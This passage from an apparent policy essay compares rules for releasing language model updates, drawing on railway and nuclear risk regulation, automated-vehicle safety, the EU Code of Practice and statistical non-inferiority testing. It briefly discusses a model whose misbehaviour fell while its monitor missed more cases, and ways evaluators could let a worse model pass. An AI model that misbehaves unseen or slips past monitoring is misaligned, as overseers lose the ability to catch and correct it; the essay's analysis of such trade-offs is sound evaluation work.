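For that reason, comparison works best in a stable system. European rules for assessing railway changes allow it as one of three methods, alongside following established codes of practice and estimating the risk explicitly. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) says station platforms suit comparison well because their construction has hardly changed in more than 170 years. For something totally new, most of the data would be educated guesses, and people can identify only the risks they can imagine. Van Veen also stresses that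 comparison assumes the existing situation is safe.

Even railway engineers do not always judge safety by total risk alone. The Swiss method first estimates the yearly risk of death for the people most exposed. If that risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 for train drivers or 1 in 100,000 for passengers, the railway must reduce it whatever the cost. The engineers weigh total risk against the cost of reducing it only when individual risk is below those limits. They also give large accidents extra weight, proportional to the square root of their severity, so one accident with 100 deaths counts ten times as much as 100 accidents with one death each. Bianco and colleagues concede that this factor is controversial, but it is compatible with global equivalence because it only changes how much each accident counts toward the total.

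### One nuclear regulator, two rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether the operators of nuclear plants may change their designs and procedures. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, lets an operator support a request with two estimates of total risk. One is the yearly frequency of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and fails. The NRC uses it as a stand-in for deaths from cancer. The other is the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures outside the plant can take effect. The NRC uses it as a stand-in for early deaths. These two frequencies put the risks from fires, floods and earthquakes on a common scale.

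The limits for core damage are as follows. Those for a large early release are ten times stricter.

| Change in the frequency of core damage, per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| A clear fall | It meets the limit on added risk |
| A rise of less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers it, normally without requiring a figure for total risk |
| A rise of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
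| A rise of more than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

An operator may combine several changes in one request and have the NRC judge their net effect against these numbers. In an invented example, an operator wants to test a pump less often, which adds 3 in a million to the frequency of core damage, and to install a backup power supply, which removes 4 in a million. Together the changes lower the frequency by 1 in a million, so the package meets the numerical limit even though the first change alone would need closer scrutiny.

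The NRC restricts such trades. The package should not increase the risk from any accident sequence that already contributes significantly to the total, turn a minor contributor into a significant one, or create a significant new sequence. An operator also should not accept a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator, in exchange for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The passage in the guide includes no reason for this last restriction, but estimates for rare events are usually less certain, so the gain might not be real.

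A plant must also keep its defence in depth, which means successive layers of protection that still work if one fails. The NRC values these layers partly because they guard against failures that nobody foresaw and no risk estimate includes. Lower total risk does not justify a change that leaves one layer without an acceptable level of protection. OpenAI raised a similar issue with its release of GPT-6 Astra, when it accepted weaker monitoring in exchange for a model that misbehaved less often. Under the NRC's approach, OpenAI would have had to show that monitoring was still adequate as a separate layer.

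A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, governs which changes an operator may make without asking first. The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations), lists eight criteria. An operator needs the NRC's prior approval if a change would do any one of these things:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report evaluates
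- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- make a new type of accident possible
- make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
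- depart from the report's methods of evaluation

Here gains in one respect do not cancel losses in another. If a change made an accident noticeably more frequent but halved the radiation it released, the operator would still need approval. Industry guidance that the NRC quotes requires a full evaluation of changes with adverse effects but lets operators skip it for changes with neutral or positive effects.

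The two rules are compatible because the criteria in 50.59 determine whether the operator may decide alone, while the guide helps the NRC decide whether to approve changes the operator may not make alone. A change that fails one criterion can therefore still go ahead after a review. Little is lost when the strict rule catches a harmless change, because the change is reviewed, not banned. Gains may offset losses only where someone other than the applicant checks the estimates. The NRC applies the same thinking to its numerical limits. It treats them as approximate when its own staff review a request, but an operator that is approving its own change may not exceed them.

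AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so they have no such second stage unless they create one. A developer could respond to a regression in one category by sending the release decision to reviewers outside the product team. If those reviewers were free to refuse the release, this would answer much of the complaint that a per-hazard rule keeps developers from replacing old models.

In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations that could move the line between the two nuclear rules. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use total-risk figures to show that a change meets the first two criteria, those on the frequency of accidents and malfunctions. A fall in the frequency of one accident could then offset a rise in the frequency of another. The other six criteria would remain, and the operator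 would have to use a risk model that the NRC had accepted for an earlier application.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the proposed limit as a rise in core damage frequency of less than 1 in 2 million per reactor per year. That is half the smallest threshold in the guide, which suits a change that nobody outside the plant reviews in advance. The committee, which advises the NRC, says early versions of 50.59 had no such figures because the industry had little experience with risk assessment. It supports the revision in broad terms but warns against introducing new vulnerabilities while removing detailed requirements. The revision was still a proposal in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) reported that the NRC had finalised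 a different rule, its first major reactor rule under the same presidential order.

### Whether the same conditions hold for language models

Railway and nuclear engineers can offset one risk against another because they have a common unit of harm, a good idea of how people use the system, and a fairly complete list of hazards that they can add up. Language models meet these conditions only partly.

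Deaths and serious injuries could serve as a common unit for the harms from bad medical advice, self-harm, eating disorders and help with violence, so a developer could in principle weigh GPT-5.6 Sol's gains in medical accuracy against its losses on self-harm. In practice, nobody has counted the injuries that follow from each kind of unsafe answer. The harm of hateful text cannot be measured in this unit, so offsetting is easier to defend among physical harms than between physical harms and other harms.

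Rates of use matter because a small change in a common kind of conversation can outweigh a large change in a rare one. Suppose a new model gives two more unsafe answers per 10,000 conversations about self-harm and three fewer, equally harmful, per 10,000 about medication. If users have a million conversations of each kind in a month, unsafe answers fall by 100. If they have two million about self-harm and one million about medication, unsafe answers rise by 100. An estimate of use that is wrong by a factor of two can therefore change whether the new model appears safer overall.

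Transport has similar problems. Spouge and Skjong note that risk per kilometre can mislead when people compare fast and slow ways of travelling, while risk per hour can confuse when activities differ in length. But a railway operator knows roughly how many trains it will run, whereas a language model's traffic shifts with each new version and differs between products.

Average risks from different hazards can be added even when the hazards share a cause, as long as the evaluator counts each harm once. The NRC treats this addition as mathematically correct because the hazards are independent, but independence is not required. If one retraining run makes a model more willing to help with both fraud and cyberattacks, the total expected harm is still the sum of the two. However, a shared cause makes very bad outcomes more likely because several hazards worsen together, and an average does not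 show this.

The sum fails when one hazard changes how much harm another does. In GPT-6 Astra, for example, the number of unnoticed cases of misbehaviour is the total number of cases multiplied by the share that the monitor misses. In the invented figures used earlier, misbehaviour halved but the share missed roughly doubled, so the number of unnoticed cases was almost unchanged. No fixed weight on monitoring could capture this, because losing a percentage point of detection adds twice as many unnoticed cases in a model that misbehaves twice as often. For such pairs, an evaluator has to model the combined result instead of adding two scores.

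Double counting is a more ordinary problem. An answer that encourages a teenager with an eating disorder to self-harm could count under both eating disorders and self-harm, so an improvement in such answers would offset twice as much as it should. Reactor analysts avoid this by working with accident sequences, each with its own frequency. AI developers instead sort prompts into categories and seldom trace what happens after the model answers.

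### Hazards that nobody measures

An update that reduces total harm from the measured hazards reduces harm overall only if any increase in harm from unmeasured hazards is smaller. In the example at the start of this section, the measured total falls by 28 injuries a year. If the new model also gives worse advice about home electrical repairs, which nobody tested, and 35 more people a year are injured as a result, the update causes more injuries than it prevents.

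The NRC calls this kind of doubt completeness uncertainty. It accepts that analysts cannot calculate some contributions to risk, such as how well an organisation performs. Operators can extend the analysis, apply stricter limits to the part they can measure, or argue that what they left out is too small to matter. They can also design a change so that it doesn't affect the parts of the plant missing from the analysis. A developer who retrains a model can rarely limit the change in this way, because training can alter behaviour on any subject. Adding a filter for one kind of request comes closer to a limited change.

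But the per-hazard rule also covers only the hazards that someone measures. A model could get no worse in any tested category and still give the bad advice about electrical repairs. The rule can even miss a loss within a tested category, as with GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content. An incomplete list of hazards is a problem for any comparison between models.

Global equivalence can have an advantage when a new model causes unanticipated harm, because a large net gain can offset that harm. Suppose one candidate reduces measured injuries by 28 in total but worsens one category, and another reduces them by 3 and worsens none. The per-hazard rule would pass only the second. But if each also causes ten unanticipated injuries, the first still causes 18 fewer injuries than the old model, while the second causes 7 more.

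A measured loss may, however, be evidence of losses on hazards that weren't tested. If training made a model more likely to comply with requests and its answers on self-harm got worse, its answers on related, untested subjects may have got worse too. A developer who just subtracts the loss from the gains ignores that evidence. Gains can also be evidence of improvement on untested hazards, so the existence of such hazards doesn't settle which rule is better. It still gives a developer reason to find out why a category got worse before deciding that the gains outweigh the loss, and to require more than a minimal overall improvement.

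The developer also needs to check whether the verdict holds under other reasonable assumptions. The NRC requires operators to show this for their risk estimates, and the same check works for weights and rates of use. In the opening example, the new model prevents 30 medical injuries and causes two from self-harm, so it is safer on the measured hazards unless one self-harm injury counts more than 15 times as much as one medical injury. People who disagree about whether the right ratio is one or five can still agree on the release. They could not do so for Sol's trade between self-harm and eating disorders, because its break-even weight is 2.6 and ratios of one and five would give opposite verdicts.

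## When no hazard may get worse

A supporter of per-hazard non-regression can accept that an update reduces total harm and still object to it, because a total doesn't show who gets hurt. Adding up harms may also mean combining harms that people can't compare, counting a disaster like any other loss, and overlooking anyone who depended on the behaviour that got worse. Each objection has a serious reply, and none applies equally to every hazard.

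### The people who lose are not the people who gain

In an earlier example, a new model cut injuries from bad medical advice from 90 to 60 a year but raised injuries from unsafe answers about self-harm from 10 to 12. Suppose it has a million users. If they all face both risks equally, each user's yearly risk falls from 100 in a million to 72 in a million, and nobody has reason to complain. But if only 1% of users talk to the model about self-harm, their total risk rises from 1,090 in a million to 1,260, while everyone else's falls from 90 to 60. The model passes global equivalence in both cases, because total injuries fall from 100 to 72 either way.

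People have long argued about this kind of trade in automated driving. In 2017 the German transport ministry's ethics commission concluded that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. This standard, called positive risk balance, resembles global equivalence, with human drivers in place of the predecessor model.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also quote another researcher, Goodall, who warned that a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians might not be acceptable, even though it saves 900 lives on balance. Pedestrians would bear the added risk of a car that only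 its occupants chose and benefit from.

Koopman and Widen report that an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face a greater risk, even if total harm falls. This is per-hazard non-regression applied to groups of people instead of hazards. The experts applied it to each new car model or update, so a company could not use a good average across its fleet to justify a bad release.

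Koopman and Widen also warn of a "risk subsidy". Suppose a company fits its cars with automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, and then adds an automated driving feature that causes some. The cars may still crash less often than the average car, which is older and often lacks automatic braking, even though they would be safer with the driving feature off. Similarly, an AI developer could release a less safe model together with a better filter. To measure the new model's own effect on safety, the developer would have to compare the old and new models with both behind the new filter.

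The law also does not let a negligent driver offset a death against lives saved elsewhere. Koopman and Widen add that US regulators usually act against particular dangerous features, as when Tesla recalled cars that rolled through stop signs, rather than against a car's overall crash rate. But liability for one death and permission to sell a product are separate questions. For example, a hospital can owe damages for a negligent operation without having to close.

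Defenders of positive risk balance answer that waiting leads to avoidable deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that companies should deploy automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Defenders can also point out that the feared shift of risk doesn't appear in data from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in the US. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites the company's figures for 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Crashes with serious injuries were 85% less frequent than for human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and the reduction was 82% for both cyclists and motorcyclists. On these figures every group was safer, so Waymo's cars would pass both rules. The department notes that the results come from one operator and may not hold for others.

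Koopman doubts that lower total risk is enough to keep the public's trust. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he recalled that the robotaxi company Cruise had to shut down operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though Cruise claimed its data showed much lower total risk.

The British government has proposed a position between the two. The Department for Transport writes that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users. But under its draft principle, vehicles need only avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, which allows some increase without specifying how much. If "disproportionate" means out of proportion to the gains elsewhere, the principle would even let safety gains for some groups offset some added risk to others.

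When the Department for Transport asked for views in 2025, 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question wanted a principle of equality and fairness. Some opponents called fairness irrelevant to road safety, and others thought planned UN rules already covered it. The consultation on the draft ran until September 9, 2026, and the final version is due before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

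For language models, the argument about who loses is strongest when the victims don't use the model. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack gains nothing from better answers about eating disorders. The argument is weaker when the same users face both risks.

Keeping the old model also harms people, and they gain nothing from the delay. A rule that lets no risk rise protects people who happened to face little risk from the old model, and it can block a change that would spread risk more evenly. Hazard categories are kinds of harm, not groups of people, so anyone concerned with who bears the risk needs results by group, whichever rule the developer uses.

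### Harms with no agreed rate of exchange

People disagree about how much hateful text would be as bad as one dangerous answer to a suicidal user. If a new model gets no worse on any hazard, they don't have to settle the question, because the model is at least as safe overall as the old one however they weight the hazards. The per-hazard rule therefore lets people with very different values accept the same release.

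Some people object to the comparison itself. The German ethics commission rejected any calculation that offsets one life against another when a crash is unavoidable, though it conceded that reducing the number of innocent victims might sometimes be justifiable. But it was willing to license cars on the basis of total harm. The two positions are consistent if choosing a victim is worse than lowering a risk for people nobody can yet identify. Releasing a language model is more like licensing a car, because the developer doesn't know who will receive the unsafe answers.

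The main reply is that the developer can't avoid trading one hazard against the other, because it has to run one of the two models. If it keeps the old model because the new one is worse on self-harm, it accepts more hateful answers. If it had built the models in the opposite order, the same rule would have led it to accept more unsafe answers on self-harm to avoid more hateful ones. No fixed weighting of the two hazards can explain both decisions. The familiar view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it doesn't explain them either, since the developer's own product causes the harm in both cases.

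People who disagree about the exact rate may still agree that one more crude insult is worth accepting if it comes with a hundred fewer dangerous answers on self-harm. The lack of an agreed rate is therefore a good reason to reject a trade only when the two sides are close.

### Harm that nobody can make good

Suppose an update prevents 50 deaths a year but doubles the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The extra risk amounts to ten expected deaths a year, so expected deaths fall by 40 a year and the update passes global equivalence. But if the attack happens, it would take 20,000 years of saving 50 lives a year to make up for it. A person who accepts this arithmetic can still reject the update, because the average would only emerge over a period far longer than anyone's life.

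A developer who shares this worry can keep global equivalence and give disasters more weight. The weighting that the Swiss railways use for large accidents would multiply those ten expected deaths by 1,000, and the update would fail. But weighting works only if someone can estimate the chance of an attack. For biological weapons, a plausible estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which makes the weighted total little better than a guess. The per-hazard rule requires only evidence that the risk has not risen, although that can be hard to get too.

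Irreversible harm also removes the chance to correct a mistake. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with a worse score on self-harm, it promised to keep monitoring the model. Monitoring helps when harm comes in many separate cases, because the developer can withdraw the model after the first few. With a biological attack, the first sign may be the attack itself, and withdrawing the model doesn't take back information someone already has. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI lists difficulty of reversal among the features that help identify a systemic risk, roughly a large-scale risk from the most capable models.

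However, every death is irreversible, including one that follows bad medical advice. A few hazards stand out because their worst case is so large and leaves no second chance. That is a reason not to let those few get worse, but it doesn't justify blocking an update because the new model produces slightly more gore.

Even for the worst hazards, a risk isn't acceptable just because it is no higher than the previous model's, so an upper limit on the risk itself would fit the argument better.

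### People who rely on one behaviour

A crisis line that adopted a model because it responded well to suicidal callers gains nothing from an update that improves answers on fraud but worsens those on self-harm. The loss may also be larger than one would expect from the scores, because the staff learned when to trust the old version and may trust the new one in cases it now handles worse.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will need to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she may keep trusting its predictions for them.

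To test the effect, Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to play a 150-round game. In each round, a worker decided whether an object was defective, with advice from a computer assistant that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. The worker could instead ask for the correct answer to be worked out, which earned nothing. The assistant made errors in a pattern that workers could learn. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares.

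After 75 rounds, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when the update introduced no new errors, but when it did, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate assistant.

The payoffs explain part of this result. A worker who always knew when to trust the assistant would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting a single wrong answer cost 16 cents. In a longer game, or one with smaller penalties, workers might have earned more with the better assistant, especially since their performance settled again after the disruption.

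A developer can answer much of this complaint without holding back the update. It can announce which behaviours changed and keep the old version available while businesses test the new one. Other users then get the improvements at once. This helps businesses with staff who run tests, but it does little for someone who talks to a chatbot about self-harm every night and never reads release notes.

### The nearest existing rule for AI

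Appendix 2 of the EU's *Code of Practice* comes closest to a per-hazard rule for AI models. Under the test described earlier, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on one systemic risk if it meets several conditions. The new model may not score higher on any relevant benchmark by more than a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no other difference, such as in the model's behaviour or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The developer must also have examined how the risk could arise and foresee no scenario materially different from those for the reference model.

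The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it causes no material increase in the risk. The developer must also allow a wide enough margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. Appendix 2 gives no figures for "negligible", "minor" or the margin.

Since the benchmark condition covers every relevant score, a lower score on one benchmark can't make up for a higher score on another, even within the same risk. In this respect Appendix 2 is stricter than a rule that compares one average score per hazard.

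The benchmarks measure a model's capabilities, not its refusals. Suppose an update is no better at chemistry than its predecessor but refuses fewer questions about chemical weapons. Its benchmark scores stay the same, and it loses the status only if the developer knows, or has reason to suspect, that the change in refusals raises the risk. A much more capable model fails the benchmark condition even if it refuses every dangerous request. Developers' new top models are usually more capable than the ones they replace, so the status mainly suits smaller models and modest updates.

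The status exempts a developer from some duties and leaves others in place.

| Duty under the code | Does it apply to a "similarly safe or safer" model? |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | No, for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | No, for that risk |
| Send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months | No, if the model has the status for every risk the developer identified |
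| Identify the risks and run its own evaluations | Yes |
| Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and report the reasons | Yes |

A developer may also skip outside evaluation if it searched early and found nobody qualified. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the status can also exempt a developer from publishing summaries of its safety documents.

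If the reference model loses its status, Appendix 2 gives the developer six months to find another reference or complete the skipped work, and doesn't require the developer to withdraw the newer model during that time. The code's separate rules on unacceptable risk still apply.

Under those separate rules, a developer may put a model on the market only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. The developer can therefore still release a model that is worse than its predecessor on all four risks the code names, after a full assessment. If a model qualifies as similarly safe, the developer must still find its risks acceptable.

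The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists no amendment to the July 2025 text. The code's signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently. Interpretation of the code is still developing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains who inside a company should manage systemic risk, but it does not cover Appendix 2. Developers also keep considerable discretion over how they assess biological risks, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, and their methods and baselines differ.

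### How finely to divide the hazards

A developer can make the per-hazard rule easier to pass by using broader categories, because the rule forbids offsetting a loss with a gain in another category but allows it within the same category. In OpenAI's August 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.8 points lower than its predecessor on violent illicit behaviour and 1.0 point higher on non-violent illicit behaviour. Neither change was statistically significant, but they illustrate the arithmetic. With a tolerance of half a point, Sol would fail on violent illicit behaviour. If OpenAI had merged the two categories with equal weights, the combined score would have risen by 0.1 points and Sol would have passed.

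Risk can also rise for one group of people while it falls overall. Waymo's 92% fall in crashes that injured pedestrians doesn't show that every kind of pedestrian is safer. Some respondents to the Department for Transport doubted that automated cars would reliably recognise wheelchair users, or children, whose height makes them harder for sensors to detect. Wheelchair users make up a small share of pedestrians, so their injuries could rise while the total fell sharply. Several respondents wanted separate incident figures for each type of road user.

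Splitting a category can make the rule stricter but never looser, provided that the broad score is a fixed weighted average of the narrow ones and the tolerance stays the same. If no narrow category worsens by more than half a point, their average can't worsen by more than half a point. But the average can stay within that limit while a narrow category exceeds it, as Sol's results on illicit behaviour show.

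If a developer keeps splitting, each category eventually contains a single prompt. The rule then requires the new model to get right everything that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues call an update that meets this standard globally compatible. In symbols, h₁ is the old model, h₂ is the new one, and A(x, h(x)) means that the model's answer to input x is appropriate. The update is globally compatible if

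A(x, h₁(x)) ⇒ A(x, h₂(x)) for every x

where ⇒ means "implies". Gains on other inputs count for nothing here, however large they are.

Almost no update meets this standard. Bansal and colleagues used a compatibility score to measure how close updates come. The score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, or 100% minus the negative flip rate. They trained simple models on 200 examples, and then new versions on 5,000, to predict whether convicts would reoffend, patients would die in hospital or borrowers would fail to repay. The new versions performed better overall in all six comparisons, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

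These models were far simpler than language models, and a 25-fold increase in training data is a drastic update. Still, every GPT upgrade that Xu and Wu tested also introduced reliable regressions.

Developers can reduce the number of new errors through training. A model normally learns by minimising a loss L, which is larger the worse its answers are. Bansal and colleagues minimise

L + λD

instead. D equals the ordinary loss on examples that the old model got right and zero on all others, and the developer chooses λ, which is zero or greater. Mistakes on examples that the old model got right therefore count 1 + λ times as much as other mistakes. With λ = 1, they count double. In the researchers' tests, the first improvements in compatibility cost little overall performance, but high compatibility could cost a good deal. A developer can therefore avoid some new errors cheaply, but a demand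 for no new errors at all could mean giving up much of the improvement.

Bansal and colleagues also define a less demanding standard, local compatibility. An update meets it for a particular user if the new model is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. The crisis line needs this for conversations about suicide but may not need it for questions on chemistry. A globally compatible update is locally compatible for every user, just as a model that gets no worse in any category passes under every choice of weights.

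A developer can use the reasons for a per-hazard rule to decide where to divide the categories. Two kinds of answer should be separated if different people bear the harm, if people have no agreed way to compare the harms, if only one could lead to a catastrophe, or if businesses rely on one and not the other. Answers about self-harm to teenagers and to adults belong in separate categories because different people bear the harm. Answers to two differently worded questions about the same drug from similar users probably don't, because an improvement on one can reasonably make up for a loss on the other. Each added category also requires more test data, so a developer can't create one for every difference.

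### Who may redraw the categories

Categories sometimes have to change because people find new ways to misuse models, old tests become too easy, or a category turns out to include harmless requests. But a developer that redraws the categories after seeing a new model's results can merge one that got worse with one that improved.

Allowing developers to split categories but not merge them would not solve the problem. Splitting makes the rule stricter in principle, but a loss that is clear in a large set of prompts can look like chance in each of several smaller ones. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as a pass could therefore hide a loss by splitting the category in which it occurs.

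A better safeguard is to test both models under the old categories and the new ones for one release, and to require the new model to pass under both. The developer still has its old prompts and usually its old model, so this takes little more work than running the tests twice. If an old category was faulty, the developer can publish the failing result and its reasons for discounting it, so that readers can judge the explanation. OpenAI did this when it attributed GPT-5.5's lower score for hate to translation requests.

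This reveals a loss that occurs in the same release as the change in categories, but not a later loss. Once a developer has merged self-harm with eating disorders, the next model can get worse on self-harm without failing. Someone outside the company should therefore have to approve removing or merging any category that the public or businesses rely on.

Under the EU's code, developers can't drop the four risks that it names, but they decide through their own process which other risks count as systemic. In doing so, they must draw on examples such as risks to public mental health and risks from hateful content. When a developer changes the document that sets out its safety procedures, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. The four named risks are broad, however, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons counted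 as one, and none of them covers self-harm.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because developers still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling developers how to make them. A developer could still merge two categories, but would have to do so publicly.

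## How to test every category for regression

Chance fluctuations in test scores make a per-hazard rule hard to apply. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as its predecessor in 21 independent categories, and each measured score is equally likely to rise or fall. The chance that no score falls is 1 in 2²¹, or about one in two million. Even if a third of the categories tie on average, the chance is only about 1 in 5,000.

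Banning any measured fall in a category's score would block better models too. If a new model had truly improved in all 21 categories by one standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference between two scores, at least one score would still fall 97% of the time. A developer therefore has to allow for chance, either in the new model's favour or against it.

### Three rules for passing a model

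Zhang and colleagues compare three rules for releasing a model. The table states each rule for a single category and gives its chance of releasing a harmful model in two examples. In the table, d is the measured rise in the share of unsafe answers, e is the tolerance and s is the standard error of d.

| Rule | The model passes if | One category, large loss | 32 categories, one slightly beyond its tolerance |
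|---|---|---|---|
| Measured difference alone | d ≤ e | 6.7% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | d − 1.645s ≤ e | 55.8% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority test | d + 1.645s ≤ e | 0.083% | 2.6% |

The factor 1.645 sets a one-sided error rate of 5%, which is the chance of failing a model within its tolerance under "no detected harm", or of passing a model outside its tolerance under the non-inferiority test.

In the example with a large loss, the category's true score falls by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Under the "no detected harm" rule, the model fails only if the measured loss exceeds 0.05 + 0.1645, or 0.2145. The true loss is slightly below this threshold, so the model passes with probability 0.558. To pass the non-inferiority test, it would need a measured gain of at least 0.1145, which happens by chance with probability 0.00083.

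If the standard error doubles to 0.20, a developer would release the same model 81% of the time under the "no detected harm" rule and 0.8% of the time under the non-inferiority test. As the data get noisier, these figures approach 95% and 5%. A developer that uses "no detected harm" can therefore make a bad model easier to release by testing it less. Under a non-inferiority test, a developer with too little data will usually have to keep the old model.

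*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on comparing prediction models, explains the logic of the non-inferiority test. The test assumes that the new model is worse by at least the tolerance unless the data refute this. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming no change, so a lack of evidence counts in the new model's favour.

The example with 32 categories comes from a simulation. Zhang and colleagues gave each category 512 paired results and a tolerance of 2 points. One category truly lost 2.2 points, and the other 31 each gained 8. This model passed the "no detected harm" rule in 99.7% of 20,000 trials.

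That figure is for a model only a fifth of a point beyond its tolerance, a small harm that is hard to detect. But in the same set-up, a category could lose about 4.6 points, more than twice the tolerance, and still pass half the time. The rule also becomes laxer as categories are added, because testers who look for harm in many places usually demand stronger evidence in each to avoid false alarms. With a single category, the harmful model passed 92.7% of the time.

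### What "no statistically significant difference" covers

OpenAI's system cards call two models comparable when they find no statistically significant difference, which is the "no detected harm" rule with a tolerance of zero. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) specifies an exact paired McNemar test. It rates the new model as comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant on hate, where its score fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, and on extremism, where it fell from 100% to 94.3%.

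A McNemar test excludes the prompts that both models pass or both fail, and tests whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. If the earlier guess of 53 extremism prompts is right, the old model passed all of them and the new one failed three. Three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the loss is not significant. At the usual 5% threshold, six new failures with no fixes would be significant but five would not, so a model could go from no failures to failing almost one prompt in ten and still count as comparable.

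By contrast, the same three failures in 53 prompts would pass a non-inferiority test only with a tolerance of about 14 points, because at 95% confidence the true rate of new failures could be as high as 14%. Even with no failures, 53 prompts could not rule out a true rate of 5%. A test set of that size therefore cannot show that a new model is within one point of a near-perfect predecessor.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 17.3-point rise on eating disorders, which OpenAI did not count as significant, supports the same conclusion. A McNemar test treats rises and falls alike, so if OpenAI used that test again, a 17.3-point fall with the same number of changed prompts would also have counted as comparable.

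The data are too thin to show whether these models truly got worse in the categories OpenAI called comparable, but the word "comparable" suggests that the data settled the question. A confidence interval for each difference would let readers apply their own tolerance. OpenAI already prints 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests in its card for GPT-6 Astra, but the same card describes a regression on hateful images only as "not statistically significant".

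### Passing every category at once

A release decision that requires every hazard category to pass needs no correction for the number of tests. People usually make that correction because 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average even if nothing is wrong. But suppose a new model is truly worse on self-harm by more than the tolerance. The self-harm test wrongly passes it at most 5% of the time, and every other category must pass too, so the chance of releasing it is at most 5%. Zhang and colleagues take this argument from an established method called intersection–union testing. It holds even when results in different categories are correlated.

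Requiring a model to pass in every category can also fail good models. In another simulation, a model had truly improved by one point in every category, and the tolerance was 2 points. With 512 results per category, it passed 96% of the time with one category, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 results per category, it passed practically every time, even with 32 categories.

A good model can be more likely to pass when chance errors are correlated across categories. With 512 results per category, its pass rate rose from 24% to 96% when the errors were the same in all 32 categories, because it then had one chance to fail through bad luck instead of 32.

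A developer still needs a correction to publish a separate verdict for each category with 95% confidence that all of them are right. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) divides the permitted error among the categories, which allows verdicts such as "safe overall, but worse on self-harm". However, the correction makes the test harder to pass. In the simulation with 32 categories and 512 results in each, the corrected non-inferiority test almost never passed the improved model.

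### How many prompts the test needs

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of prompts per category, n, that is enough to pass a good model reliably:

n ≥ (W² / 2g²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

W is the width of the range of possible results. It is 2 because an answer can change from safe to unsafe (+1), from unsafe to safe (−1) or not at all (0). The gap g is the distance between the model's true change and the limit set by the tolerance. K is the number of categories, α is the accepted chance of releasing a model that breaks the rule, and β is the accepted chance of rejecting the good model.

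Take 20 categories, a gap of 2 points, a 5% chance of a wrong release and an 80% chance of passing the good model. Then:

- W² / 2g² = 4 / (2 × 0.02²) = 5,000
- √ln(1/0.05) + √ln(20/0.2) = 1.73 + 2.15 = 3.88
- n = 5,000 × 3.88², or about 75,000 with unrounded figures

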